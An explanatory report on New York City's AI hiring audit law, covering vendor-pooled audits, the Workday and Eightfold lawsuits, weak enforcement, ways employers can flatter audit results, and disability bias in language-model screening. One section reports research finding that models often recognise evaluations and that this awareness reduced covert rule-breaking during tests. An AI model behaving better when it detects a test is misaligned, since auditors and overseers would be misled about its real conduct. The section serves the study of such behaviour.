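A hypothetical New York retailer uses a vendor's résumé screener. The vendor adds the retailer's criteria to its own prompt and sends the combined prompt with each résumé to a developer's language model, which returns a score. The retailer rejects everyone who scores below 70 without further review, so the law covers the tool, assuming the criteria leave room for judgment in the scoring.

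In January, the vendor completes an audit based on last year's records from 40 customers, including the retailer. The women's impact ratio is 0.95. The retailer posts the result and may rely on it for a year. The ratio mostly reflects other companies' criteria, but the model and the retailer's prompt have not changed since the auditor's data ended.

In March, the developer withdraws the old model, and the vendor moves all its customers to the successor. The January figures come from a model the product no longer uses. The gap may have grown, shrunk or reversed, because tests have found such changes from one model to the next.

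The rule does not mention updates, and its only explicit trigger for a new audit is that a year has passed. A candidate could argue that the retailer now has an unaudited tool, because the law defines a tool as a "computational process" and a different model now carries out that process. That argument is reasonable, but the city has not published an answer to it. The retailer may not know that the model has changed unless its contract requires the vendor to report it.

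In June, a recruiter replaces "two years in retail" with "a stable work history and excellent written English". The new criteria could put parents and immigrants at a disadvantage. The January figures are no longer evidence about the retailer's screening, only about the vendor's product under other criteria. The case for a new audit is weaker than in March, because the vendor's software is the same and the city's rules let customers with different jobs share one audit. A vendor could plausibly argue that the criteria are an input to the tool rather than part of it.

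Rewriting the prompt may well require the retailer to give candidates a new notice, even if it doesn't require a new audit, because the notice has to name the qualifications that the tool will assess. If the old notice mentioned only retail experience, it no longer describes what the model assesses.

In September, the retailer starts to screen software engineers with the same product. The January data may include engineers who applied to other customers, but none whom the retailer assessed. The city's position is clearest in this case. The retailer doesn't need a new audit under that position, because customers hiring for different jobs may share one.

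By the following January the retailer needs a new audit, and its records now come from four different configurations. Combining them can hide a drop in women's pass rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied each month. Half of the men passed all year. Half of the women passed until the end of May, but only 38% did after the June rewrite. Over the year, 5,160 of 12,000 women passed, or 43%, so the ratio of their pass rate to men's is 0.86. Since June it has been 0.76. The city allows an audit to cover a limited period, with an explanation, so the auditor could report the later months separately, but the rule does not require this. Pooling the retailer's records with those of the other 39 customers would dilute the drop further.

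A new audit may not use new records. Gerchick and colleagues compared reports from 2023 with their successors from 2024, and some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones.

### Model version and prompt in published audits

The published summary doesn't have to state the model version, the prompt or the settings. The closest requirement is the "distribution date", the day the employer began using the tool, which would let readers compare the start of use with the period the data covers. Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits, and in 62% they couldn't identify the job the employer used the tool for. Version numbers were often missing too, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, the researchers found it hard to tell whether the tool had also changed.

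These counts cover tools of every kind, and audits of language-model products could be more informative. But even a careful version number would leave much out, because in a product such as Gem's AI Ranking, each user defines the criteria. To interpret a ratio for such a product, a reader would need to know the product's release, the developer's model behind it, and something about the criteria. Publishing every customer's prompt would be impractical, but an auditor could report how many sets of criteria the data included and how much the ratios varied among them.

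### The case for and against the vendor's audit

Sample size is the best argument for a shared audit. A firm that receives 60 applications a year will never have the hundreds of people per group needed for a reliable ratio. A small firm also shouldn't have to pay an auditor to examine a product that the same auditor has just examined for someone else. If the law required every customer to commission its own audit, small employers would probably stop using these tools or publish unreliable ratios.

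A shared audit is also the better way to find faults in the parts that customers share. Suppose the vendor's software garbles the names of foreign universities when it converts résumés into text. Each employer might have too few affected applicants to notice, but the vendor's combined records could show that the product passes one ethnic group less often at almost every employer. The vendor could then correct the fault for every customer. Buyers could also compare products by their ratios, but only if the vendors' customers hire for similar jobs.

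The main objection to a shared audit is that the employer controls some of the settings that matter most, and the audit doesn't test them. Gerchick and colleagues make this point about cut-offs, which vary widely between employers that use the same tool. The objection is stronger for language models, because an employer that rewrites the criteria changes the scores themselves, not just the cut-off applied to them.

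A vendor's audit can support the limited claim that pooled results showed gaps of a certain size, given the model and product prompt in use at the time and the criteria that customers happened to write. That helps an employer choose a product, but it is weak evidence that the employer's own prompt is fair, and almost no evidence if the employer's criteria differ from everyone else's. A vendor could solve the March problem by keeping the same model until the next audit, if the developer still offered it, but preventing the June and September changes would mean removing the flexibility that customers pay for.

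### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as agent

Local Law 144 doesn't make vendors responsible for the audit, but a federal lawsuit in California is testing whether they can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large vendor of human-resources software, in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them despite being qualified. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies the claims. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, quotes a company statement that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

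So far the court has decided which claims may proceed and what evidence Workday must hand over, but it has not found that the software is biased.

The most important ruling for vendors is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that the software vendor Workday could be an agent if, as the plaintiff, Mobley, alleges, its customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, whether a person or software did that job. She reasoned that if vendors were exempt, companies could escape liability by handing hiring decisions to someone else's software. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated on purpose.

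Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. According to the complaint, Workday's software did more than apply each employer's criteria "in a rote way".

Workday also objected that Mobley had not identified a specific practice to challenge, because its tools vary by customer. Lin accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that a component common to all customers could be causing the discrimination. To prove this, the plaintiffs will presumably have to separate that component's effect from that of each customer's settings. A pooled impact ratio combines the two, so it would be of limited help to either side.

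In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claims together, according to CDF Labor Law's *Federal Court Grants Preliminary Certification in Landmark AI Hiring Bias Case* (2025). In March 2026, as HR Dive reported, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she also refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims.

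On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even for people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law makes a vendor directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to show first that a customer is liable. They have since filed a fourth amended complaint, and Workday has answered it, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers.

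### Who holds the evidence

A May 2026 ruling on evidence bears more directly on audits. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' requests for Workday's internal bias tests and its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Attorney-client privilege protected the tests and their results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data was outside Workday's control because the company had no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. Its contract, quoted by CDF Labor Law (2026), gives customers "all right, title and interest" in their content. Some customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday.

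New York's shared audit depends on a vendor being able to assemble its customers' records. Under a contract like Workday's, the vendor may need its customers' cooperation, and those that agree may differ from the rest.

The ruling on privilege also affects what the public can learn. Houston Harbaugh, which reports that Lin left Beeler's decision in place, advises companies to keep tests meant for legal advice separate from those they run to comply with regulations. A vendor that follows this advice may publish the ratios New York requires and keep more revealing tests confidential. There is a reasonable case for the privilege, since companies might test less if every bad result became evidence against them. But an employer may not get to see the tests that could show how the product handles criteria like its own.

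The rulings do not settle what happens when an employer writes its own prompt for a general-purpose model. Like Workday's software, the model takes part in the decision if the employer follows its answer. But the developer sells a general tool and may not know that anyone screens applicants with it, so it is harder to argue that the employer delegated hiring to the developer. The employer's position is much clearer, because delegating a decision doesn't remove its liability and, without a vendor in between, it has chosen nearly everything except the model.

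### *Kistler v. Eightfold*: scores as consumer reports

A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns consumer reporting rather than bias. The defendant is the vendor of the Match Score tool. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether scoring applicants triggers duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports such as credit reports and background checks. As of October 2026, the claim was still a theory, and there was no finding that Eightfold had broken the law.

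If the theory succeeds, candidates could gain rights that no bias audit gives them. An employer that obtains a consumer report on an applicant must first get the applicant's written permission, and must provide a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then dispute errors. If a model had credited an applicant with one year of experience instead of ten, the applicant could find the mistake, even if the tool's impact ratios were perfect.

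The theory fits a vendor better than an employer that prompts a model itself. The Act is aimed at companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rate a résumé the applicant submitted is evaluating it for their own company. The developer provides the model, but calling each answer a report that the developer compiled about the applicant would be a stretch. A win for the plaintiffs might therefore give candidates more protection when an employer buys a score than when it produces one with its own prompt.

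## How are bias audits avoided or gamed?

A company can screen candidates with a language model and never have it audited. It can also commission an audit and keep the result private, or publish an audit based on data that makes the tool look less biased than it is. Researchers have counted the published audits fairly carefully, but they know much less about the private ones and very little about how often anyone skews a result on purpose.

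### Few employers have published an audit

The most systematic search for published audits took place in October and November 2023, about four months after New York City began to enforce Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant might. The students had up to 30 minutes to search each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, they found 18 with a published audit (5%) and 13 with a public notice about an automated tool (3%). Only 11 had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had a published audit.

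The 5% figure may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers sampled from a list that included companies they already knew had published an audit. The count of notices may be too low, because the students didn't apply for jobs and couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, which ran until November 2024, found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

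The 95% of employers without a visible audit didn't necessarily break the law. An employer may have no automated tool, use one in a way the law doesn't cover, have never heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it decided not to publish, or that it posted where the students didn't find it. Only some of these explanations are lawful, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing restaurant hygiene grade is easy to spot because anyone can see that the restaurant serves food, but outsiders can't see whether a company used software to score applicants.

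The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The researchers had no power to check these answers.

### Reasons for having no audit

Employers' lawyers and auditors described similar reasoning to a trade publication in September 2023. The article, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public audits from only five companies. Paul White, who audits employers at Resolution Economics, said several clients had put their audits aside after the city published its final rule in April 2023. They reasoned that people were involved enough in their decisions to keep the tool outside the law's definition.

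Some of those employers were probably right. But Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, said that in many cases recruiters will not manually review all of the lowest-ranked applications, even though employers often say they don't trust scores blindly. The law probably covers a ranking used that way.

Other companies discussed switching off their tools for New York jobs. This would legally avoid the audit, and New York applicants would go through a process without the tool. The companies could keep using the unaudited tools everywhere else.

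An employer that prompts a general-purpose model has even less reason to expect questions. When a company buys a screening product, the vendor may name the company in its advertising or publish its own audit. When a recruiter uses a chatbot instead, outsiders have no screening product to look for.

### Audits that employers keep private

The best evidence about unpublished audits comes from auditors. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Drawing on these interviews, Wright and colleagues report that several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule.

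The audits that Wright and colleagues found look much better than that. Only nine of the 386 measurements in 13 different reports were impact ratios below 0.80. That is what one would expect if employers published good results and kept bad ones private, though the researchers say they can only speculate about the cause. Pooling, which hid poor ratios in the pymetrics records, could also explain the results.

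Wright and colleagues identified one employer that may have withdrawn a bad result. Before their study began, the employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. It may instead have stopped using the tool in New York, and it did not answer the researchers' questions.

The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues is less one-sided. Of its 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80, always for a racial or ethnic group or a combination of race and sex. The conflict with the earlier count is less direct than it looks, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a small group can easily have a low one by chance. Still, many employers publish figures that a plaintiff's lawyer could use, so if employers are withholding unfavorable audits, they are not withholding all of them.

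Employers have a strong incentive not to publish their audits. At $1,500 a day, a year without a published audit could cost at most about $547,500, as Wright and colleagues calculate, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A published ratio of 0.65 could be used as evidence in that lawsuit. The city offers no protection to employers that publish, and no federal agency has promised any, so a lawyer could reasonably tell a client that not publishing is less risky. One lawyer told Fleischer-Black that some companies may also have read the duty to "publish" as a duty to inform only candidates. That reading is hard to defend, because the city's rule requires employers to post the summary in the employment section of their website.

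Published audits can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers or auditors often posted the new year's report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures for anyone who had not saved a copy. The researchers lost one report because someone removed it before they had archived it. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

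### What the State Comptroller found

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

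These were potential violations, so the number does not establish that 17 companies broke the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Its writers, Timko and Schmidt, write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces it. DCWP did not use its enforcement workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

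The 32 companies the city checked came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The city was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, and its review could not have found an employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it had not received many, as Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools. In 75% of the calls, the complaint never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Candidates are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

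DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and tool demonstrations in its investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. This leaves the main gap in enforcement open, because complaints are least likely to expose employers that publish no audit.

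Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's new commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients in November, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described Levine's AI strategy as emphasizing enforcement of existing laws, which include Local Law 144. But WilmerHale also lists pricing and subscription cancellation among his early priorities, so hiring audits will have to share the new staff with that work. The firm also sells compliance advice, which gives it some reason to make enforcement sound imminent.

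### Choices that can flatter a result

An audit can follow the rule and still give a misleadingly good result, because the employer, the vendor and the auditor choose much of what goes into it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said their own firm would never do this. The remark is evidence from someone who knows the work that the rule leaves room for cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it.

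An employer that could choose the audit period after seeing the results could make a tool look less biased than it is. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.75, because it passes 50% of men and 37.5% of women, and 200 of each apply every quarter. By chance, the observed ratio will reach 0.80 in about 29% of quarters, and the probability of this happening at least once in four quarters is about 74%. The employer could therefore usually publish a ratio of at least 0.80 without misreporting any numbers.

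Some reports from 2024 seemed to reuse the previous year's data, but Gerchick and colleagues found that others used newer data, sometimes mixed with older data. This shows that auditors use discretion in choosing data, but it doesn't explain their choices. An unusual data period can have an innocent explanation. Three of the five early audits that Fleischer-Black compared used data from 2022, apparently because the companies had prepared for the law's original enforcement date of January 2023.

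**Pooling.** The same five audits differed enormously in size.

| Employer | Applications | Lowest ratios reported |
|---|---|---|
| NBCUniversal | 4.1 million, from several employers | 0.82 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.65 among groups of at least 15, 0.33 among smaller ones |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 |

The largest audits had the best results, but this could have happened even if the tools were no different. The Hartford's auditor warned that, with such small samples, some of its figures "may be volatile or meaningless". Pooling can also hide real differences between jobs or employers. The published summary would not show whether a company joined a vendor's pooled audit because its own ratio was poor or because its own sample was too small.

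**Candidates of unknown race or sex.** Auditors leave these candidates out of the ratios, and 83% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection had some. Several had more candidates with missing information than with known information. To find out how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range in which each group's true selection rate could lie. If *s* members of a group are known to have passed, *n* are known to have applied, and *x* candidates are unknown, the range is:

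s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower end of the range counts all the unknown candidates as members of this group who failed, and the upper end counts them as members who passed. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women passed, and the sex of another 400 candidates is unknown. The published ratio for women, their pass rate divided by the men's, is 0.96. If all 400 were women who failed, the women's pass rate would be 480 ÷ 1,400, or 34%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If all 400 were women who passed, the ratio would be 1.26.

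Under these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown candidates are very unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these candidates were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. So the published ratios are less certain than they look, but the calculation doesn't show that the true ones are lower. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown candidates passed, which the rule does not require.

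Evidence of actual rule-breaking is stronger for this choice than for the others. The city forbids auditors to guess a candidate's race or sex, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that the practice persists, often based on names. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half male. If a company assigned candidates to the two halves at random, the pass rates would be nearly equal however biased the tool was.

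Some published audits used test data made up of invented scores that had no connection with the tool. Such an audit can still look convincing. Gerchick and colleagues describe one, based entirely on test data, whose dashboard coded results as green, yellow or red and showed every result as green. Another auditor gave its clients' tools a "pass" on various standards even when the race or sex of most candidates was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

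An auditor's choice of comparison group can change a result considerably. The city compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, so by its definition no impact ratio can exceed 1.00. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, evidently because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. For example, if a group with a 45% pass rate is compared with a tiny group at 75%, its ratio is 0.60. If the auditor disregards the tiny group and the next highest rate is 60%, the ratio is 0.75. The second figure may well be more sensible, since a tiny group makes a poor basis for comparison, but a reader would still want to know whether the auditor chose the comparison group before or after seeing the numbers.

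Limited access to data can skew an audit. Employers have to publish the audit, but vendors often hold the records. Auditors said that some vendors resisted handing them over and that confidentiality agreements got in the way. One interviewee said that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after the initial results indicated a problem. Those clients may have been cooperating, but if auditors get more data and look again only after a bad first result, the remaining errors will mostly make the tool look less biased than it is, even if nobody has falsified anything.

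Auditors aren't always independent enough to prevent gaming. Some companies had another department do their early audits, on the theory that it counted as independent, although the city's rule excludes anyone who works for the employer. Two interviewees thought it was a problem that auditors are paid by the company they audit. There is strong evidence that audits depend on discretionary choices, and credible testimony that some companies break the rules on data. It is not known whether employers or auditors often choose data to get a better ratio.

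### Models that recognize a test

An older scoring tool would treat a test applicant differently from a real one only if somebody had programmed it to. A language model processes the whole request, so its answer can depend on signs that the request is artificial. An employer could therefore honestly submit the exact configuration it uses and still get an audit result that doesn't describe its real decisions.

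Models can often recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, published in 2025, Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. People and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests. In the September 2026 hiring study, though, models asked an open question rarely recognized a fairness test once the applicants' qualifications varied.

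Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it does for other kinds of behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, also 2025) studied covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the experiments indicated that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. A model that recognized the test would therefore have looked better behaved than it was.

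Neither study looked at decisions about job applicants, borrowers or patients, and the evidence from those areas doesn't establish the same effect. Lukk's varied comparisons and Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts produced larger gaps between groups than their simpler tests. This could be because the models recognized the simpler tests as tests, or because the varied comparisons and realistic prompts contained more information. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to keep the applicants and the job the same, change only the signs that the case is a test, and see whether the gap changes.

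New York's audit is less exposed to the risk that a model behaves differently when tested, because the city normally requires historical data, which record the model's decisions about real applicants. The risk arises when an audit relies on test data, as an employer's first audit of a new prompt probably would, or when an auditor adds a correspondence test to find out whether the model reacts to names. Historical records have their own weaknesses, such as pooled prompts and missing demographics, but in this respect they are better evidence than test data.

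### Inspections, records and penalties

The usual response to these problems is that the city should inspect employers at random instead of waiting for complaints. Random inspections would reach companies that have published nothing and eventually let the city estimate how many of them use covered tools, which it can't do by searching websites. Inspectors would also need to see how recruiters work. If an employer says its model's score is just one of several factors, inspectors could use a demonstration with last week's applicants to check whether anyone opened the low-scoring résumés. DCWP has agreed to use demonstrations where appropriate, and the Comptroller's report concluded that the law lets the agency look for violations without a complaint.

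Inspections don't have to be very frequent to give employers a stronger reason to comply. Suppose an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of about $547,500 for a full year. If the city inspects one employer in a hundred each year, the expected fine is about $5,500, which many companies would accept to keep an embarrassing ratio private. If it inspects one in five, the expected fine is about $110,000. That could be too expensive for the city, because New York has many thousands of employers, most of them small, and Mayuga testified that her department received no new resources for this law when the city passed it. The city could start with large employers, which use AI in human resources more often and receive enough applications for a ratio to be meaningful.

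Reliable records would deal with several of the other problems. If employers had to keep each application together with the prompt, the model's output and the final outcome, the auditor, rather than the employer, could choose the period and draw the sample. The audit would also use real decisions, which removes the concern that a model might detect a test. The records would not supply missing information about race and sex, or capture a recruiter's use of a chatbot outside the company's systems. Applicants might also object to a company storing their details for longer, so the law would have to limit how long employers keep the records and who may see them. Still, most of this information is available when the decision is made, and saving it then takes little work compared with reconstructing it a year later.

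Higher fines for failing to publish an audit are the simplest proposal and probably the weakest on their own. An employer can respond by publishing an audit or by deciding that the law doesn't cover its tool. As long as nobody checks that decision, higher fines may just lead more employers to say the law doesn't apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all audits on a public page. This would stop employers from quietly replacing or removing old reports and make missing renewals obvious. The city could also require larger employers without an audit to declare that they use no covered tool and briefly explain why. This would inconvenience companies that screen every résumé by hand, but it would give inspectors a specific statement to check, and employers could no longer avoid saying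 whether they use a covered tool by publishing nothing.

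## Can audits cover disability and other attributes missing from the list?

An employer can publish a complete and honest audit under Local Law 144 without reporting how its tool treats disabled, older or pregnant applicants. The law requires results only for the categories in the EEO-1 report, a form on which larger employers tell the federal government the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff. (The federal government has proposed ending the report.)

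### The attributes on the list

The City of New York's worked examples cover two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups. They leave out disability, age, religion, sexual orientation and pregnancy, although other laws protect applicants on all these grounds. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the federal law on disparate impact also covers religion and national origin.

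The list is a minimum, so an auditor may test for other attributes. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit reported only the required categories.

Advocacy groups told the City Council about the gap before it passed the law. In November 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union testified on the bill and listed people with disabilities among the groups that automated decision systems harm (NYCLU, 2020). Three months later the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) and a coalition that included the Autistic Self Advocacy Network asked the Council to change the bill so that hiring tools would not deprive disabled people or any other protected class of job opportunities. The Council passed the law in November 2021 without adding disability to the list of attributes that audits must cover. When the city drafted its rule, Data & Society objected that the audits would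 still cover only gender, race and ethnicity.

Neither the law nor the city's explanation of its rule gives a reason for the omission. Gerchick and colleagues, summarizing earlier research by Groves and colleagues, blame industry lobbying for the lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age. But Groves and colleagues analyzed comments on the draft rules, which came after the Council had written the list into law. Lobbying may better explain why the city did not add attributes later than why the Council left them out originally. The Council may simply have borrowed categories that employers already recorded, along with a calculation that federal agencies already used for them.

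Some attributes would also be harder to audit than others. One commenter, in a submission that the City of New York published, argued that disability, sexual orientation and religion are harder to estimate than race and gender, and that people may not feel comfortable disclosing them. This is a fair practical objection to adding those three attributes to the list, but it hardly applies to age. Most employers could find out an applicant's approximate age, and a large pool will usually have plenty of people on both sides of 40, so a ratio by age would work about as well as a ratio by sex.

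### Why a ratio works poorly for disability

Many disabled applicants don't say they are disabled. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, a study of automated interviews (2026), found that neurodivergent applicants, such as autistic people, often hide their condition and look for indirect ways to cope. One participant asks to spread long interview rounds over several days but presents this as a scheduling problem. An audit would count that person as not disabled or as unknown.

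Low disclosure leaves auditors with very small groups. If an employer has 2,000 applicants a year and 4% disclose a disability, the auditor has 80 people to study. Reliably detecting even a ratio of 0.80 at a pass rate of 50% takes roughly 390 people in each group. The 80 may also differ from disabled applicants who didn't disclose, since people with more stigmatized conditions have more reason not to.

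A single category for disability also combines people who have little in common. The definition that Meta, Google and Amazon use in job applications covers many conditions, including diabetes, past cancer, celiac disease, blindness, depression, autism and missing limbs. Suppose 100 applicants disclose a disability and four of them are deaf. A tool that scores transcripts of spoken answers fails all four, but passes half of the other 96 and half of the applicants without a disability. The pass rate for disabled applicants is then 48%, and the impact ratio is 0.96, even though no deaf applicant passed.

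Separate ratios for each condition would expose this only if enough people had the condition. Even then, the cause might be a mismatch between one person and one format. One applicant who stammers may do badly in a recorded interview but very well in a written one, while another may have no trouble with either.

Group comparisons can still work for some conditions in very large datasets. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of an interactive hiring assessment with data on 400,000 people. The researchers in that earlier study compared candidates who had used accommodations for color blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who had not, and concluded that the vendor's measures against bias were effective. Few employers have that much data, and the comparison leaves out anyone who needed an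 accommodation but didn't ask for one.

### The "screen out" test

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main federal law on disability at work, forbids selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The same provision protects groups of disabled people, but it does not depend on a group comparison, because screening out one person is enough.

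The Act also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which are changes that let a qualified person compete for a job or do it, unless these would cause the employer undue hardship. If a disability impairs someone's sight, hearing, speech or manual skills, any test they take must measure the intended ability and not the impairment, unless the job requires the impaired skill.

Suppose a deaf woman applies for a job answering customers' emails. The employer asks for recorded answers, speech-recognition software garbles her words, and a language model reads the transcript and rates her communication 2 out of 5. If she sued, a court would ask whether the score excluded her because of her disability, whether the job requires clear speech, and whether she could have answered in writing. It would not need to know how other deaf applicants fared, because she could have a claim even if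 all of them passed. For the same reason, the employer could not defend itself by showing an impact ratio of 1.00.

She would have trouble proving what happened, because she may not know that software transcribed her answers or that a model scored them. If she never told the employer that she needed a different format, the employer could also argue that it knew of no limitation to accommodate. The ADA test suits this kind of harm better than a ratio does, but it helps only if someone notices the harm.

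The notice required by Local Law 144 helps a little here, though the audit does not. The notice has to explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, and the employer must describe on its website the type of data the tool collects. But a notice that the software assesses "communication skills" might not alert a deaf applicant that it scores a transcript. The law also doesn't cover software that only transcribes, so the program that introduced the errors doesn't need an audit, even if the model that scores the transcript does.

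### Experiments with disability on a résumé

Glazko and colleagues ran one of the first tests of how a prompted language model treats signs of disability. They started with the CV of one of their own team, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real advertisement for a student research job. They made six enhanced versions of the CV, each with four added items that referred to a particular disability or to disability in general: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organization. GPT-4 ranked each enhanced CV against the original ten times.

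The enhanced CVs contained everything in the original plus extra items, so a model that gave credit for those items would have preferred the enhanced CVs. The researchers repeated the test with a customized GPT-4 they had instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people and follow principles of disability justice.

| Disability mentioned | Enhanced CV first, ordinary GPT-4 | Enhanced CV first, customized GPT-4 |
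|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

Some explanations contradicted the CVs. In one, GPT-4 wrote that the candidate with the autism-related items put less emphasis on leadership, although that CV had an extra leadership award. The customized version did better overall, but only the improvements for deafness and for disability in general were statistically significant.

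The study used one CV, one job and an old model, so its results are weak evidence about today's tools. It also can't fully separate the effect of disability from that of advocacy. GPT-4's comments mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion 290 times for the enhanced CVs and 113 times for the original, so the model may partly have penalized apparent activism. The candidate is disadvantaged either way, but an employer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

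A year later, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how models treat answers to the disability question on many application forms. They asked five small models to choose one of three candidates for a job, in about 102,000 trials across 16 occupations. The candidates had the same name, sex, race and qualifications, but one disclosed a disability, one reported having none, and one declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite.

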